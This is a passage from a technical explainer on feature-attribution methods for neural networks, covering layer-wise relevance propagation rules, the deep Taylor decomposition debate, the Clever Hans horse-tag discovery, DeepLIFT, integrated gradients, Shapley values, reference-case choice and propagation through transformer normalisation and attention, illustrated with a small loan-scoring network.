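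These fixes suit pixels better than loan applications. Under the $w^2$ rule, the lender would cite debt against the applicant with no debt, three missed payments and one unit of history. Debt would get a positive contribution because it has half of the squared weight in $h_1$.

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), a study of image classifiers, followed the layered scheme closely, using the epsilon rule near the output, the gamma rule in the middle and the $z^B$ rule near the input. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of networks in geoscience, describes a simpler mixture that other researchers had proposed as best practice. It uses the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers.

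On the loan network, using the basic rule at the output and the positive-only rule below it would give the inputs scores of (2.67, 2.33, 0) and the output bias a score of −3. Credit history still scores 0 because the hidden unit where it matters uses the positive-only rule. Mixing rules preserves negative evidence only in layers whose rule includes it.

Deconvolution and guided backpropagation change the backward pass without dividing up a score. Both compute a gradient but set negative signals to zero at each ReLU, and guided backpropagation also blocks the units that were inactive on the forward pass. In the loan network no negative signal reaches a ReLU, so for the declined applicant both methods return the ordinary gradients (2, 4, −1), which do not add up to the score. Excitation backpropagation does divide up a quantity, using the same formula as the positive-only rule.

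### Deep Taylor decomposition and the case against it

The rules so far are reasonable guesses about how to share credit. Later in 2015, members of Bach's group proposed deep Taylor decomposition, a mathematical justification for several of them. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by its value at a nearby point plus, for each input, the gradient times the change in that input. If the function is zero at that point, called the root point, the expansion divides the function's whole value among the inputs.

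A single Taylor expansion of the whole network works badly. Samek and colleagues explain that suitable root points are hard to find in a space with so many dimensions, and that the gradient of a deep network is noisy. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands each unit separately. A ReLU unit is linear wherever it is active, so its expansion there is exact.

The unit $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ shows how this leads to rules. For the applicant, debt is 2, missed payments are 1 and the unit's value is 2. A root point is any combination at which the unit just reaches zero, so debt and missed payments must add up to 1 there. Many combinations do:

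| Root point (debt, missed payments) | Debt's part of the 2 | Missed payments' part | Corresponding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | $w^2$ |
| (0.67, 0.33) | 1.33 | 0.67 | Positive-only |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 0 | None of the above |

The $w^2$ rule uses the nearest root point, and the positive-only rule uses the one reached by shrinking all the inputs with positive weights by the same factor until the unit reaches zero. Samek and colleagues see this connection between rules and root points as a strength of LRP, because an analyst can derive a rule for a layer from the values its inputs can take. After a ReLU, for example, a root point should have no negative values. The connection holds for most of the rules, but not for the flat rule, and it holds for the alpha-beta rule only in its positive-only form.

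Extending the theory from one unit to a whole network requires the assumption that each hidden unit's contribution is its value times a constant, even though that contribution also depends on everything above the unit. Samek and colleagues argue that this is plausible because the supposed constant involves sums over many units, so a change in one unit has little effect on it. In the loan network, the assumption is exactly right for $h_1$ under the basic rule, where the constant is always 2. Under the positive-only rule, the supposed constant varies from 0.8 for the applicant (2, 1, 1) to 1.33 for the applicant with three missed payments. But this network has only two hidden units to average over, so the example is weak evidence about large networks.

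Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, reject the derivation. They start from the condition that the root point must lie in the same linear region as the input, meaning the network's gradient is the same at both points and everywhere on some path between them. Outside that region, the gradient at the root point may have nothing to do with how the network treated the input. They prove that going layer by layer does not enlarge the permitted region.

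Sixt and Landgraf then checked whether the usual rules satisfy this condition. They built a three-layer network with ten inputs, ten units per layer and random weights, and computed the root points for 1,000 random inputs under four rules. Every rule put some of the root points in a different region. Some root points had exactly the same network output as the original input, so the difference between the two points could not explain the output. The network was untrained, but one counterexample is enough to show that the theory does not guarantee its own conditions.

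Their other objection is more damaging, because it would remain even if every root point were in the right region. Sixt and Landgraf prove that if the root points stay fixed while the input varies slightly, the contributions take the form of the gradient times the distance from the root point. The theory then leads back to the gradient it was supposed to improve on. If the root points instead move with the input, the way they move enters the formula, and a suitable choice can produce any contributions. For this reason, they call the theory "clearly insufficient."

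The chapter by Samek and colleagues predates this critique but contains a partial defence against it. It applies the Taylor expansion to a simplified model of each unit, not to the real network, and any root point on the unit's active side is valid for that model. The defence therefore depends on whether the simplified model is accurate, and Sixt and Landgraf respond that the term assumed to be constant is constant at best within one linear region. The defence is weaker against the objection that root points can be chosen freely. None of the three root points in the table has negative values, so the requirement for layers after a ReLU does not determine which one to use.

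Sixt and Landgraf's objections show that the derivation is a poor reason to trust the rules, not that the rules give wrong answers. Anyone using the gamma or positive-only rule therefore has to rely on tests of the results. Such tests have already found one serious fault in the positive-only rule, whose maps can stay almost the same when the network's later layers change.

### The horses and the source tag

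The best-known discovery made with LRP is that a classifier recognised horses by a line of text in the images. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest account. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching people's reactions.

They compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs labelled with 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network trained first on a much larger collection and then on PASCAL photographs. The other summarised the edge patterns in small patches of the image as a long list of numbers, called a Fisher vector, and gave the list to a linear support vector machine. LRP still applies to the second classifier, although it is not a neural network, because its calculations are also arranged in layers.

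The two classifiers were almost equally good at recognizing horses. Their average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with horses above those without, was 81.6% for the neural network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier. In the heatmaps, the neural network's contributions fell on the horse and its rider, while most of the Fisher vector classifier's fell on the lower left corner of the picture, where a small tag named the source of the photograph.

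Lapuschkin and colleagues looked through the data and found similar tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures. Nobody had noticed them, although the collection had been a standard benchmark for years. The tags cannot explain all of the classifier's success, since most horse pictures did not have one. But many of the others came from riding competitions, and in those the classifier relied on hurdles and other surroundings.

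As with Landecker's maps, the heatmap alone could not show whether the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues had also computed the two maps with different rules, using a mixture of the basic, epsilon and flat rules for the Fisher vector classifier and the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ for the neural network. So they tested the classifiers on edited pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse.

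This is much stronger evidence than Landecker had for the blurred backgrounds, because Lapuschkin and colleagues changed the suspected cue and the answer changed too.

Looking at heatmaps one at a time is slow, so the researchers also developed a procedure that groups similar heatmaps automatically. It found four groups among the heatmaps for the horse pictures. One contained horses with riders, another contained hurdles and similar surroundings, and the other two contained source tags, one in upright pictures and one in wide pictures. The procedure also revealed a flaw in the neural network that earlier visual inspection had missed. The researchers had filled in the borders of pictures to make them square, and the network was using the plain blue strips around many aeroplane pictures as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing how the borders were filled strongly affected the network's output.

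### Rules in use now

Researchers made these discoveries when they used LRP mainly on image classifiers of a few standard designs. They now apply it to many other networks, and recent papers do not share a default rule. *HiLRP* (2026), which explains vision transformers, uses the gamma rule with $\gamma = 0.25$ in linear and convolutional layers, a lower $\gamma$ in some deep convolutional stacks, and separate rules for attention. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* uses the epsilon rule in every layer of a small ReLU network, with $\epsilon = 0.1$, which it calls relatively large. As the theory predicts, the results resemble gradient times input.

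*HiLRP* justifies its choice by arguing that the gamma rule conserves the total for every value of $\gamma$, so a larger value makes the map cleaner and changes only the balance between positive and negative contributions. That may be acceptable for a picture, but the loan applicant needs to know this balance, and the same setting of 0.25 cuts the credit for a good history from −1 to −0.51.

*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) changes the network instead of the rule. It rewrites each layer as two streams with no negative weights, then applies the epsilon rule with a constant of one millionth. This leaves little reason to use the gamma rule, which reduces the influence of negative weights.

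The software has become more general too. Ancona and colleagues showed that an analyst can get the epsilon rule from ordinary gradient code by replacing the slope of each unit's function with the ratio of its output to its input. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) passes the shares back along the record of operations that programs such as PyTorch keep for computing gradients.

An analyst who is unsure which rule to use can compare several on the same trained network. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) does this with the epsilon, positive-only, gamma and alpha-beta rules. Because the network stays fixed, any difference between the explanations comes from the rules. A lender should make this comparison on test cases, before it has to explain a decision to a real applicant.

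For the loan network, the basic rule is the best of these choices. It keeps the sign and size of each term, and noisy gradients are not a concern because the network has only one hidden layer. The lender still has to report the −5 that went to the biases, and cannot credit an applicant for having missed no payments.

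## Dividing the difference from a reference case: DeepLIFT and integrated gradients

The basic rule compares every input with zero, whether or not the analyst intended that comparison. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients let the analyst choose a second case, called the reference case or baseline, and divide the difference between the two cases' scores among the inputs. The declined applicant has a score of 2, so if the reference case is an approved applicant with a score of −3, the method divides a difference of 5 points.

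### Saturation

A reference case helps most where gradients fail. At a = 1 and b = 1, the function min(1, a + b) outputs 1, and a slight change to either input leaves the output at 1. Both gradients are therefore zero, and gradient times input gives neither input any credit. Occlusion fails too, because removing either input alone also leaves the output at 1. Shrikumar and colleagues call this problem saturation. Compared with the reference (0, 0), where the output is 0, the two inputs together raise the output by 1. Since their roles are identical, each is credited with 0.5.

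The loan network also has flat regions. If the declined applicant's credit history were 4 instead of 1, the gradient for that input would be zero and the basic rule would assign it no contribution, although the score would be 1 with this history and 3 with none. In *Not Just A Black Box*, the first description of DeepLIFT, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) point out more generally that a ReLU can carry information even when it outputs zero.

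Gradients also cause sudden jumps in the contributions. For a ReLU with a single input and a bias of −10, gradient times input assigns nothing while the input is below 10. Just above 10, the output is still almost zero, but the method assigns a contribution of about 10 to the input and −10 to the bias. In a test on DNA sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues found that such jumps could make a weak match to a pattern look very important.

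### DeepLIFT's multipliers

DeepLIFT runs the network forward twice, once on the explained input and once on the reference case, and records how much every unit changed. It then works backward with multipliers. The multiplier from a unit $x$ to a later unit $t$ is the contribution of $x$ to the change in $t$, divided by the change in $x$ itself:

$$m_{x \to t} = \frac{C_{x \to t}}{\Delta x}, \qquad m_{x \to t} = \sum_y m_{x \to y}\, m_{y \to t}$$

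A multiplier is like a gradient, but it covers the whole distance from the reference case instead of a tiny step. The second formula is a chain rule, so the computer can find all the multipliers in one backward pass, as it does with gradients.

For a weighted sum, the multiplier is the weight, and the bias cancels because it is the same for both inputs. For a ReLU or another function of a single number, the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its total.

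The saturated function is a small network, 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the total inside the ReLU falls by 2, from 1 to −1, but its output falls by only 1, from 1 to 0. The multiplier is therefore 0.5, and each input gets a contribution of 0.5.

The approved applicant (1, 0, 2) has one unit of debt, no missed payments and two units of credit history. The two forward passes give these values:

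| | Declined (2, 1, 1) | Approved (1, 0, 2) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of $h_1$ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Output of $h_1$ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total of $h_2$ | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| Output of $h_2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Score | 2 | −3 | 5 |

The multiplier is 2/2 = 1 for the first ReLU and 1/3 for the second. Debt rose by 1 and acts only through $h_1$, so it contributes 1 · 1 · 2 = 2. Missed payments rose by 1 and act through both units, contributing 2 through $h_1$ and 2/3 through $h_2$, for a total of 2.67. Credit history fell by 1 and has a weight of −1, so it contributes 0.33. The three contributions add up to 5, and none of it is assigned to the biases.

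Multiplying the ordinary gradients by the same differences would give (2, 4, 1), which adds up to 7. That calculation treats $h_2$ as active over the whole distance, even though its total is below zero for two thirds of it.

### Terms that cancel inside a unit

The Rescale rule uses only a unit's overall change, so it can miss the effects of inputs that cancel each other. For the earlier applicant (2, 1, 4), with zeros everywhere as the reference case, the missed payment raises the total in $h_2$ by 2 and the credit history lowers it by 4. The total is −2 and the output stays at zero, so the multiplier is zero and neither input is assigned any contribution through this unit. But the credit history stopped the missed payment from adding 2 points to the score.

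Shrikumar and colleagues therefore added a second rule, called RevealCancel, which handles the upward and downward pushes separately. If $z^0$ is the unit's total on the reference case and $\Delta z^+$ and $\Delta z^-$ are the two pushes, the upward push gets

$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[f(z^0 + \Delta z^+) - f(z^0)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[f(z^0 + \Delta z^+ + \Delta z^-) - f(z^0 + \Delta z^-)\right]$$

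The upward push gets the average of its effects when it acts before and after the downward push, and the downward push gets the corresponding average. Here the missed payment would raise the output by 2 if it came before the credit history and by 0 if it came after, so it gets 1. The history gets −1 by the same reasoning. The two contributions still sum to zero, as they must, but the explanation now shows that the applicant's long history lowered the output.

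The researchers tested this rule on the simulated DNA sequences, where the correct answer was known. Each sequence was 200 letters long, and they had inserted patterns that one or both of two proteins bind to. When the task was to recognise sequences with both patterns, Rescale, integrated gradients and gradient times input sometimes gave one of the patterns no positive contribution. RevealCancel corrected this, but applying it to every layer also made the results noisier. It assigns contributions inside units that never switched on, and in the convolutional layers those units may have been responding only to noise. The researchers got cleaner results by using Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected one.

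### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solve the saturation problem without changing the backward pass. Their method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from the reference case $x'$ to the input $x$ and averages the ordinary gradients along the way:

$$C_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

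On the path from the approved to the declined applicant, debt is 1 + α, missed payments are α and credit history is 2 − α. $h_1$ has a total of 2α, so it is active from the start. $h_2$ has a total of 3α − 2, so it is active only for the last third of the path. The average gradients are therefore 2 for debt, 2 + 2/3 for missed payments and −1/3 for credit history. Multiplying them by the differences of 1, 1 and −1 gives (2, 2.67, 0.33), the same as under Rescale.

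DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and integrated gradients always agree on a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and a plain weighted sum at the output. Along the straight line from the reference to the input, each hidden unit's weighted sum changes at a steady rate, so the average slope of its ReLU is the change in its output divided by the change in its weighted sum. This ratio is the Rescale multiplier.

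In practice, a computer approximates the integral with an average over a number of points. With only two points, halfway and at the end, $h_2$ would be active at one of them, and the contributions would be (2, 3, 0.5). The error is visible because these add up to 5.5 instead of 5. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend always checking the sum and adding points if it is too far off. They usually needed between 20 and 300 points to get within 5%, and up to 1,000 for a translation system, whereas DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass.

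### The axioms and what they settle

Integrated gradients is based on a set of axioms. Completeness, which is conservation applied to a difference, requires the contributions to add up to the gap between the two scores. An input the function does not depend on must get zero contribution. If one function is a weighted sum of two others, its contributions must be the same weighted sum of theirs. Two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values must get equal contributions.

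A further axiom, implementation invariance, separates integrated gradients from DeepLIFT. Two networks that give the same output for every possible input must produce the same contributions, however differently someone has built them. Otherwise, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains, the contributions may carry information about the architecture. Sundararajan and colleagues give this pair of networks as a counterexample to DeepLIFT:

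$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$$

$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$$

They subtract the 1 at different stages, but their outputs are always equal. Both give 1 at (3, 1) and 0 at the reference case (0, 0). The Rescale rule divides the difference into (1.5, −0.5) on $f$ and (2, −1) on $g$, while integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) on both.

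Sundararajan and colleagues make the same criticism of layer-wise relevance propagation. It applies to the version that leaves biases out of the denominator, which gives the same two answers as DeepLIFT here, but not to the basic rule, which assigns a share to the biases. On ReLU networks the basic rule equals gradient times input, and it gives (3, −1) in both cases.

For a lender, this failure means that a programmer could reorganise the network without changing any decisions and still change the stated reasons. Experiments are needed to show how often this would matter. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT approximated integrated gradients well on several image and text networks, especially simple ones. The exception was a recurrent network whose units multiply two signals together. The Rescale rule gave poor results on that network, where its contributions need not add up to the difference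 in output from the reference case.

Integrated gradients is not the only method that can satisfy the axioms. Any path from the reference case to the input that never turns back gives a way to divide the difference, and the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. But Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that an average over several paths can satisfy all the same axioms. The most important method that averages over paths comes from game theory.

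### Shapley values

In the loan network, debt earned either 2 or 4 points depending on whether it was filled in before or after the missed payment. The Shapley value avoids choosing an order by averaging over all of them. With $N$ as the set of all $n$ inputs and $v(S)$ as the score when the inputs in $S$ have their real values and the rest have their reference values, the contribution of input $i$ is

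$$C_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. With an all-zero reference, debt accounts for 2 points in half of the six orders and 4 in the other half, so it gets the average, 3. The table compares the methods for the declined applicant.

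| Method | Against (0, 0, 0) | Against the approved (1, 0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | (2.67, 3.33, −1) | (2, 2.67, 0.33) |
| Integrated gradients | (2.67, 3.33, −1) | (2, 2.67, 0.33) |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | (2.67, 2.83, −0.5) | (2, 2.67, 0.33) |
| Shapley value | (3, 2.5, −0.5) | (2, 2.5, 0.5) |

Every triple adds up to 5 because both reference cases have a score of −3. RevealCancel matches Rescale in the last column because all three differences push the score up, so nothing cancels. In the middle column, debt is the main reason according to the Shapley value, while missed payments are the main reason according to the other methods.

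These disagreements arise because integrated gradients changes all the inputs together while the Shapley value changes them one at a time, not because either method is wrong. An example is the function min(a, b), the smaller of two numbers, at a = 1 and b = 3, compared with zeros. Integrated gradients gives the whole output to a, because a is the smaller number all along the path. The Shapley value gives each input 0.5, because raising either one alone leaves the minimum at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients, call the preference for one answer over the other "somewhat subjective".

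Lundberg and Lee (2017) argue for the Shapley value in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They prove that, within a broad class of additive explanations, only the Shapley value satisfies three requirements. The contributions must add up to the prediction, and missing inputs must get zero. The third requirement, consistency, is that if a model changes so that an input's effect grows or stays the same whatever other inputs are present, its contribution must not fall. They also asked people to divide credit in simple stories. In one, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and the group earned a dollar for each correct answer by its best member. The Shapley value divides the 5 dollars into 3, 2 and 0, and people's answers were much closer to this than to the original DeepLIFT's division. Shrikumar and colleagues' original rule for maximum nodes would have given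 all 5 dollars to the best member, as would the rule in Landecker and colleagues' algorithm. The stories support the Shapley value as a fair way to divide credit, which is different from tracing how a network computed its score.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation, since an exact calculation requires running the network on every combination of inputs. Many combinations may also be unlike anything in the training data, such as an applicant with twenty missed payments and almost no credit history. The straight path of integrated gradients has a milder form of this problem, since it passes through applicants with half a missed payment.

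Analysts also have to decide what "missing" means. They can fill in reference values regardless of the other inputs, as in the table, or average over the values that usually go with the known inputs. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, prefer reference values. Averaging can give a contribution to an input the model never uses, merely because that input is correlated with one it does use. A lender could then cite a reason that played no part in the calculation.

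### DeepSHAP

Lundberg and Lee built DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values, from DeepLIFT. It finds Shapley values for the small components of a network, where they are easy to compute, and combines them with DeepLIFT's chain rule. The original version uses the average input as its reference case. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the approximation as exact for linear and ReLU layers with a single reference case, but in the loan network the Rescale rule gives credit history 0.33, while its Shapley value is 0.5. Chen and colleagues describe the rules more accurately. Rescale puts all of a unit's inputs into one group, finds the group's Shapley value and divides it in proportion, while RevealCancel does the same with two groups.

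Chen and colleagues also correct the choice of reference. To compare an applicant with a population, one should explain the applicant against many of its members and average the contributions, instead of explaining the applicant once against the population's average. The two procedures agree for a linear model but can differ for a nonlinear one.

Chen and colleagues' version, G-DeepSHAP, also extends propagation to scores that a lender rents from another company. The lender divides its score among its inputs, including the rented score, and sends the rented score's contribution to the company that produced it. That company divides the contribution among its own data and sends back the result. Neither has to reveal its model, but they must cooperate and use the same reference cases. Chen and colleagues tried this on a simulated chain of fraud, credit and bank models. They warn that the method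 does not guarantee implementation invariance, and suggest exact methods or simpler models where the stakes are high. An exact calculation is feasible for a lender with only a handful of inputs.

### A different approved applicant

All these methods depend on the reference case, and changing it can matter more than changing the method. Suppose the lender compares the declined applicant with another approved applicant, (1, 1, 2), who also has one missed payment. This applicant's score is −1, so there are 3 points to divide. Rescale, integrated gradients and the Shapley value all give contributions of (2, 0, 1), because both hidden units act as plain weighted sums everywhere between the two applicants.

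Missed payments were the main reason for the refusal when the refused applicant was compared with the first approved applicant. They contribute nothing in the comparison with the second, because both people have missed one payment. Credit history contributed −1 under the basic rule, which counted in the refused applicant's favour. Compared with either approved applicant, it counts as a reason for the refusal, because both of them have a longer history.

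All of these answers are true. One unit of credit history helps compared with none and hurts compared with two. But a lender that chose the reference case after seeing the results could make missed payments the leading reason or remove them from the explanation.

Using the second approved applicant, (1, 1, 2), as the reference also solves a problem with the basic rule. That rule gave the applicant with four units of debt, no missed payments and one unit of history, whose score is 3, no credit for having missed no payments. The Rescale rule divides the difference of 4 into 6 for debt, −2 for missed payments and 0 for credit history, so the lack of missed payments now counts in the applicant's favour.

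### The input-shift problem

Anyone who relies on an implicit zero has a further problem, which Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, demonstrated. Zero depends on how someone chose to record the data. If every input in the data shifts by a constant $m$, a change of bias in the first layer cancels the shift completely:

$$b_{\text{new}} = b_{\text{old}} - w^T m$$

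Suppose the lender starts recording credit history as $x_3 - 2$, so that two units of history become zero. The second hidden unit needs a bias of −2 to compensate. The network then gives every applicant the same score as before, and its weights and gradients stay the same. But the declined applicant's history is now −1 instead of 1, so multiplying it by the gradient of −1 gives a contribution of +1 instead of −1. The biases account for −7 instead of −5, so the total is still 2 and the conservation check still passes.

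Kindermans and colleagues showed the same effect on a network that reads handwritten digits, by recording the pixels from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1. Plain gradients did not change, since they do not depend on the recorded values. Gradient times input changed, and so did integrated gradients with zero as the reference. Integrated gradients with the darkest pixel value as the reference stayed the same, because that value shifted with the data. When the researchers then shifted the data by a checkerboard pattern, the checkerboard appeared in the heatmaps, even with the darkest value as the reference.

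The last result arose because the researchers used a uniform image of the darkest value as the reference, whereas the original black image would have become a checkerboard in the new coding. It therefore doesn't count against reference cases in general. If the reference case is recoded in the same way as the explained input, the difference between them stays the same. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) calls this property affine scale invariance and compares it to adjusting a model from Fahrenheit to Celsius. The approved applicant (1, 0, 2) becomes (1, 0, 0) in the new coding, and with the reference recoded too, the contributions are still (2, 2.67, 0.33). With zero as the reference in both codings, they would change from (2.67, 3.33, −1) to (2.67, 2, 0.33).

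This kind of recoding is routine. Many analysts subtract the average from every input before training, so an input of zero means an average applicant. Gradient times input then compares every applicant with the average, even if nobody intended it.

### Choosing the score

The raw score is the safer default for a network like the lender's because probabilities flatten out at high scores. A lender may still prefer a probability, which applicants can understand more easily.

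Converting the scores to probabilities also changes the contributions. A sigmoid turns the scores of −3 and 2 into probabilities of 4.7% and 88.1%. The Rescale rule divides the difference of 83.3 percentage points into 33.3, 44.4 and 5.6. These are the old contributions multiplied by a constant, so their order and proportions stay the same. Integrated gradients gives 31.7, 45.0 and 6.6 instead. The two methods no longer agree because the sigmoid adds another curved step after the hidden layer. If the lender averages over many reference cases, even the Rescale proportions can change, because each case has its own constant. A lender that shows probabilities should therefore say that it explained the probability, and should not mix these contributions with others computed from the score.

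With several classes, the analyst must also decide whether to explain one class or a contrast. An input that raises every class's score by the same amount has no effect on the probabilities, yet it gets a large contribution to each score. Shrikumar and colleagues remove this common part by subtracting the average over all $n$ classes:

$$C'_{i,c} = C_{i,c} - \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} C_{i,k}$$

To compare two particular classes, it is better to subtract the contributions to one from the contributions to the other. If a lender's network chose between approving an application, declining it and sending it to a human, the contributions to "decline" minus those to "send to a human" would show why the network declined the application instead of sending it to a human.

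### Choosing the reference

Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" The options differ mainly in the question they answer.

Zero is the usual and convenient choice for images, where it often means a black background. Ancona and colleagues note that many networks give an output near zero for it, but also that it is ambiguous, because zero represents missing information and can also be a real value. In the loan network, a zero reference means a comparison with someone who is excellent in two respects and very poor in the third, which is rarely useful. Zero can mislead even for images. When Chen and colleagues explained an image classifier against a black reference, dark areas that seemed important received almost no attribution, and averaging over 1,000 random training images corrected this.

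Using the average case as the reference takes little compute and represents the whole population, but the average may not match any real person. The average of the two approved applicants, for example, has half a missed payment. Against this reference, the declined applicant's contributions under Rescale are (2, 1.5, 0.5). Averaging the contributions measured against each of the two real applicants instead gives (2, 1.33, 0.67). The difference is small here, but it can grow in a network with more curved steps.

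Using a sample of real cases as the reference avoids imaginary people but takes more computation. Chen and colleagues got consistent results with 1,000 cases in their tests. Choosing a different sample still changes the question being answered. When they explained a 74-year-old man's predicted risk of dying within 15 years using a sample from the general population, age and sex contributed most. When the sample contained only older men, sex no longer contributed, age mattered less and physical activity became much more important. They recommend grouping people by meaningful features that people cannot change, which also makes the remaining contributions more useful to the person concerned. A lender would have to think carefully before doing the same, because comparing applicants only with others of the same age or sex would hide any effect those features had on the decision.

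The reference can also be chosen by its score. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing an input with a score near zero, so that the contributions can be read as shares of the whole score. They add that the input should also contain no signal, because tiny changes to an ordinary picture can bring its score for a given class to zero. *Explaining a prediction in some nonlinear models* (Izzo, 2019) places the reference at the decision threshold, so the contributions show which inputs moved the case across it. In the loan network the threshold is a score of 0, and the nearest point to the declined applicant with that score is (1.81, 0.62, 1.10). Measured from there, the contributions are (0.38, 1.52, 0.10), which add up to the full score of 2. This answers a precise question about the decision, but no real applicant has 0.62 missed payments, and other points on the threshold would give different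 contributions.

An approved case is real, and using it as the reference fits what a declined applicant is likely to ask: what did the people who got the loan have that I didn't? But there are many approved cases, and the two in this section give different results for missed payments. The lender should either average the contributions over a sample of approved applicants or set a rule for picking one before it explains any refusal. Which of these suits a legally required notice depends on what the lender must disclose.

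## Propagating contributions through language models

The loan network only adds up weighted inputs and applies ReLUs. Language models also multiply and divide by numbers that depend on the input, and at those steps the older rules can lose nearly all of the score or count part of it twice.

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. It computes a score for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Most current language models are transformers, networks that repeat the same few steps in every layer. Layer normalisation, which rescales each token's numbers to keep them in a manageable range, and attention, which lets a token take in information from other tokens, are the two steps that make it difficult to propagate contributions.

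### Normalisation

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a list from each number and divides the result by the list's spread (its standard deviation). The list (3, 1) has a mean of 2 and a spread of 1, so it becomes (1, −1). If the first input rises to 3.1, its distance from the mean and the spread both rise to 1.05, so the first output is still 1. Small changes to the second input have no effect on it for the same reason. The gradients of the first output with respect to both inputs are therefore zero, and gradient times input assigns no contribution to either.

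In longer lists the individual contributions need not be zero, but they still cancel out. For (3, 1, 2) the first output is 1.225, and gradient times input gives 0.612, 0.204 and −0.816, which add up to zero. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derive how much of the total survives the step from the outputs $y$ back to the inputs $x$:

$$\sum_i C_{x_i} = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}(x)}\right) \sum_i C_{y_i}$$

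The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, only about a millionth of the total contribution passes through.

The gradient is zero here because small changes to the inputs don't change the output, but the output still has to be attributed to the inputs. Ali and colleagues therefore treat the spread as a constant during the backward pass. For (3, 1), the first output is then half the first input minus half the second, so the contributions are 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to 1. Doubling both inputs doesn't change the output, so the contributions should also stay the same, and they do.

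### Attention

In attention, every token has a key and a value, which is the information it can pass on. The token taking in information also has a query. The model multiplies this query by each key to get a matching score, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and adds up the weighted values. In a real model, queries, keys and values are lists of numbers, but single numbers are enough to show the problem.

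Suppose two tokens have attention scores of 2.2 and 0, which give weights of about 0.9 and 0.1. If their values are 1 and 5, the output is 0.9·1 + 0.1·5 = 1.4. With the weights held fixed, this is a weighted sum of the values, and the tokens contribute 0.9 and 0.5.

Gradient times input lets the attention weights vary. Raising the first matching score moves weight from the value of 5 to the value of 1, which lowers the output. The gradient for that score is 0.9·(1 − 1.4) = −0.36, and multiplying it by 2.2 gives −0.79. But the score is a product of a query and a key, and gradient times input assigns the full −0.79 to each. Adding these to the 1.4 assigned to the values gives 1.4 − 0.79 − 0.79 = −0.18, which has the wrong sign.

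Ali and colleagues proved that conservation fails in this way whenever the matching scores and the values vary together, which is likely, because both come from the same tokens. They also checked this on trained models, and in a transformer that classified handwritten digits, the sum of the contributions tended to fall as the score rose.

### Holding the weights fixed

Ali and colleagues' method, conservative propagation, runs gradient times input with both the spread and the attention weights marked as constants in the code. It took 0.012 seconds per sentence, against 0.017 for ordinary gradient times input, because there is less to compute. The prediction itself took 0.024 seconds.

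They tested the method on nine datasets of text, molecules and digits. For text, they started with a sentence of blank placeholders and restored the real tokens in order of contribution, largest first. If the order is good, the model's probability for the correct class rises early, so its average over the whole process is high. These are the averages for two collections of film reviews:

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB |
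|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 |
| Gradient times input | 0.847 | 0.920 |
| Attention weights fixed | 0.855 | 0.911 |
| Spread fixed | 0.907 | 0.935 |
| Both fixed | 0.908 | 0.939 |

Fixing both the attention weights and the spread beat gradient times input on all nine datasets, but most of the improvement came from fixing the spread. Fixing only the attention weights made the result slightly worse on IMDB.

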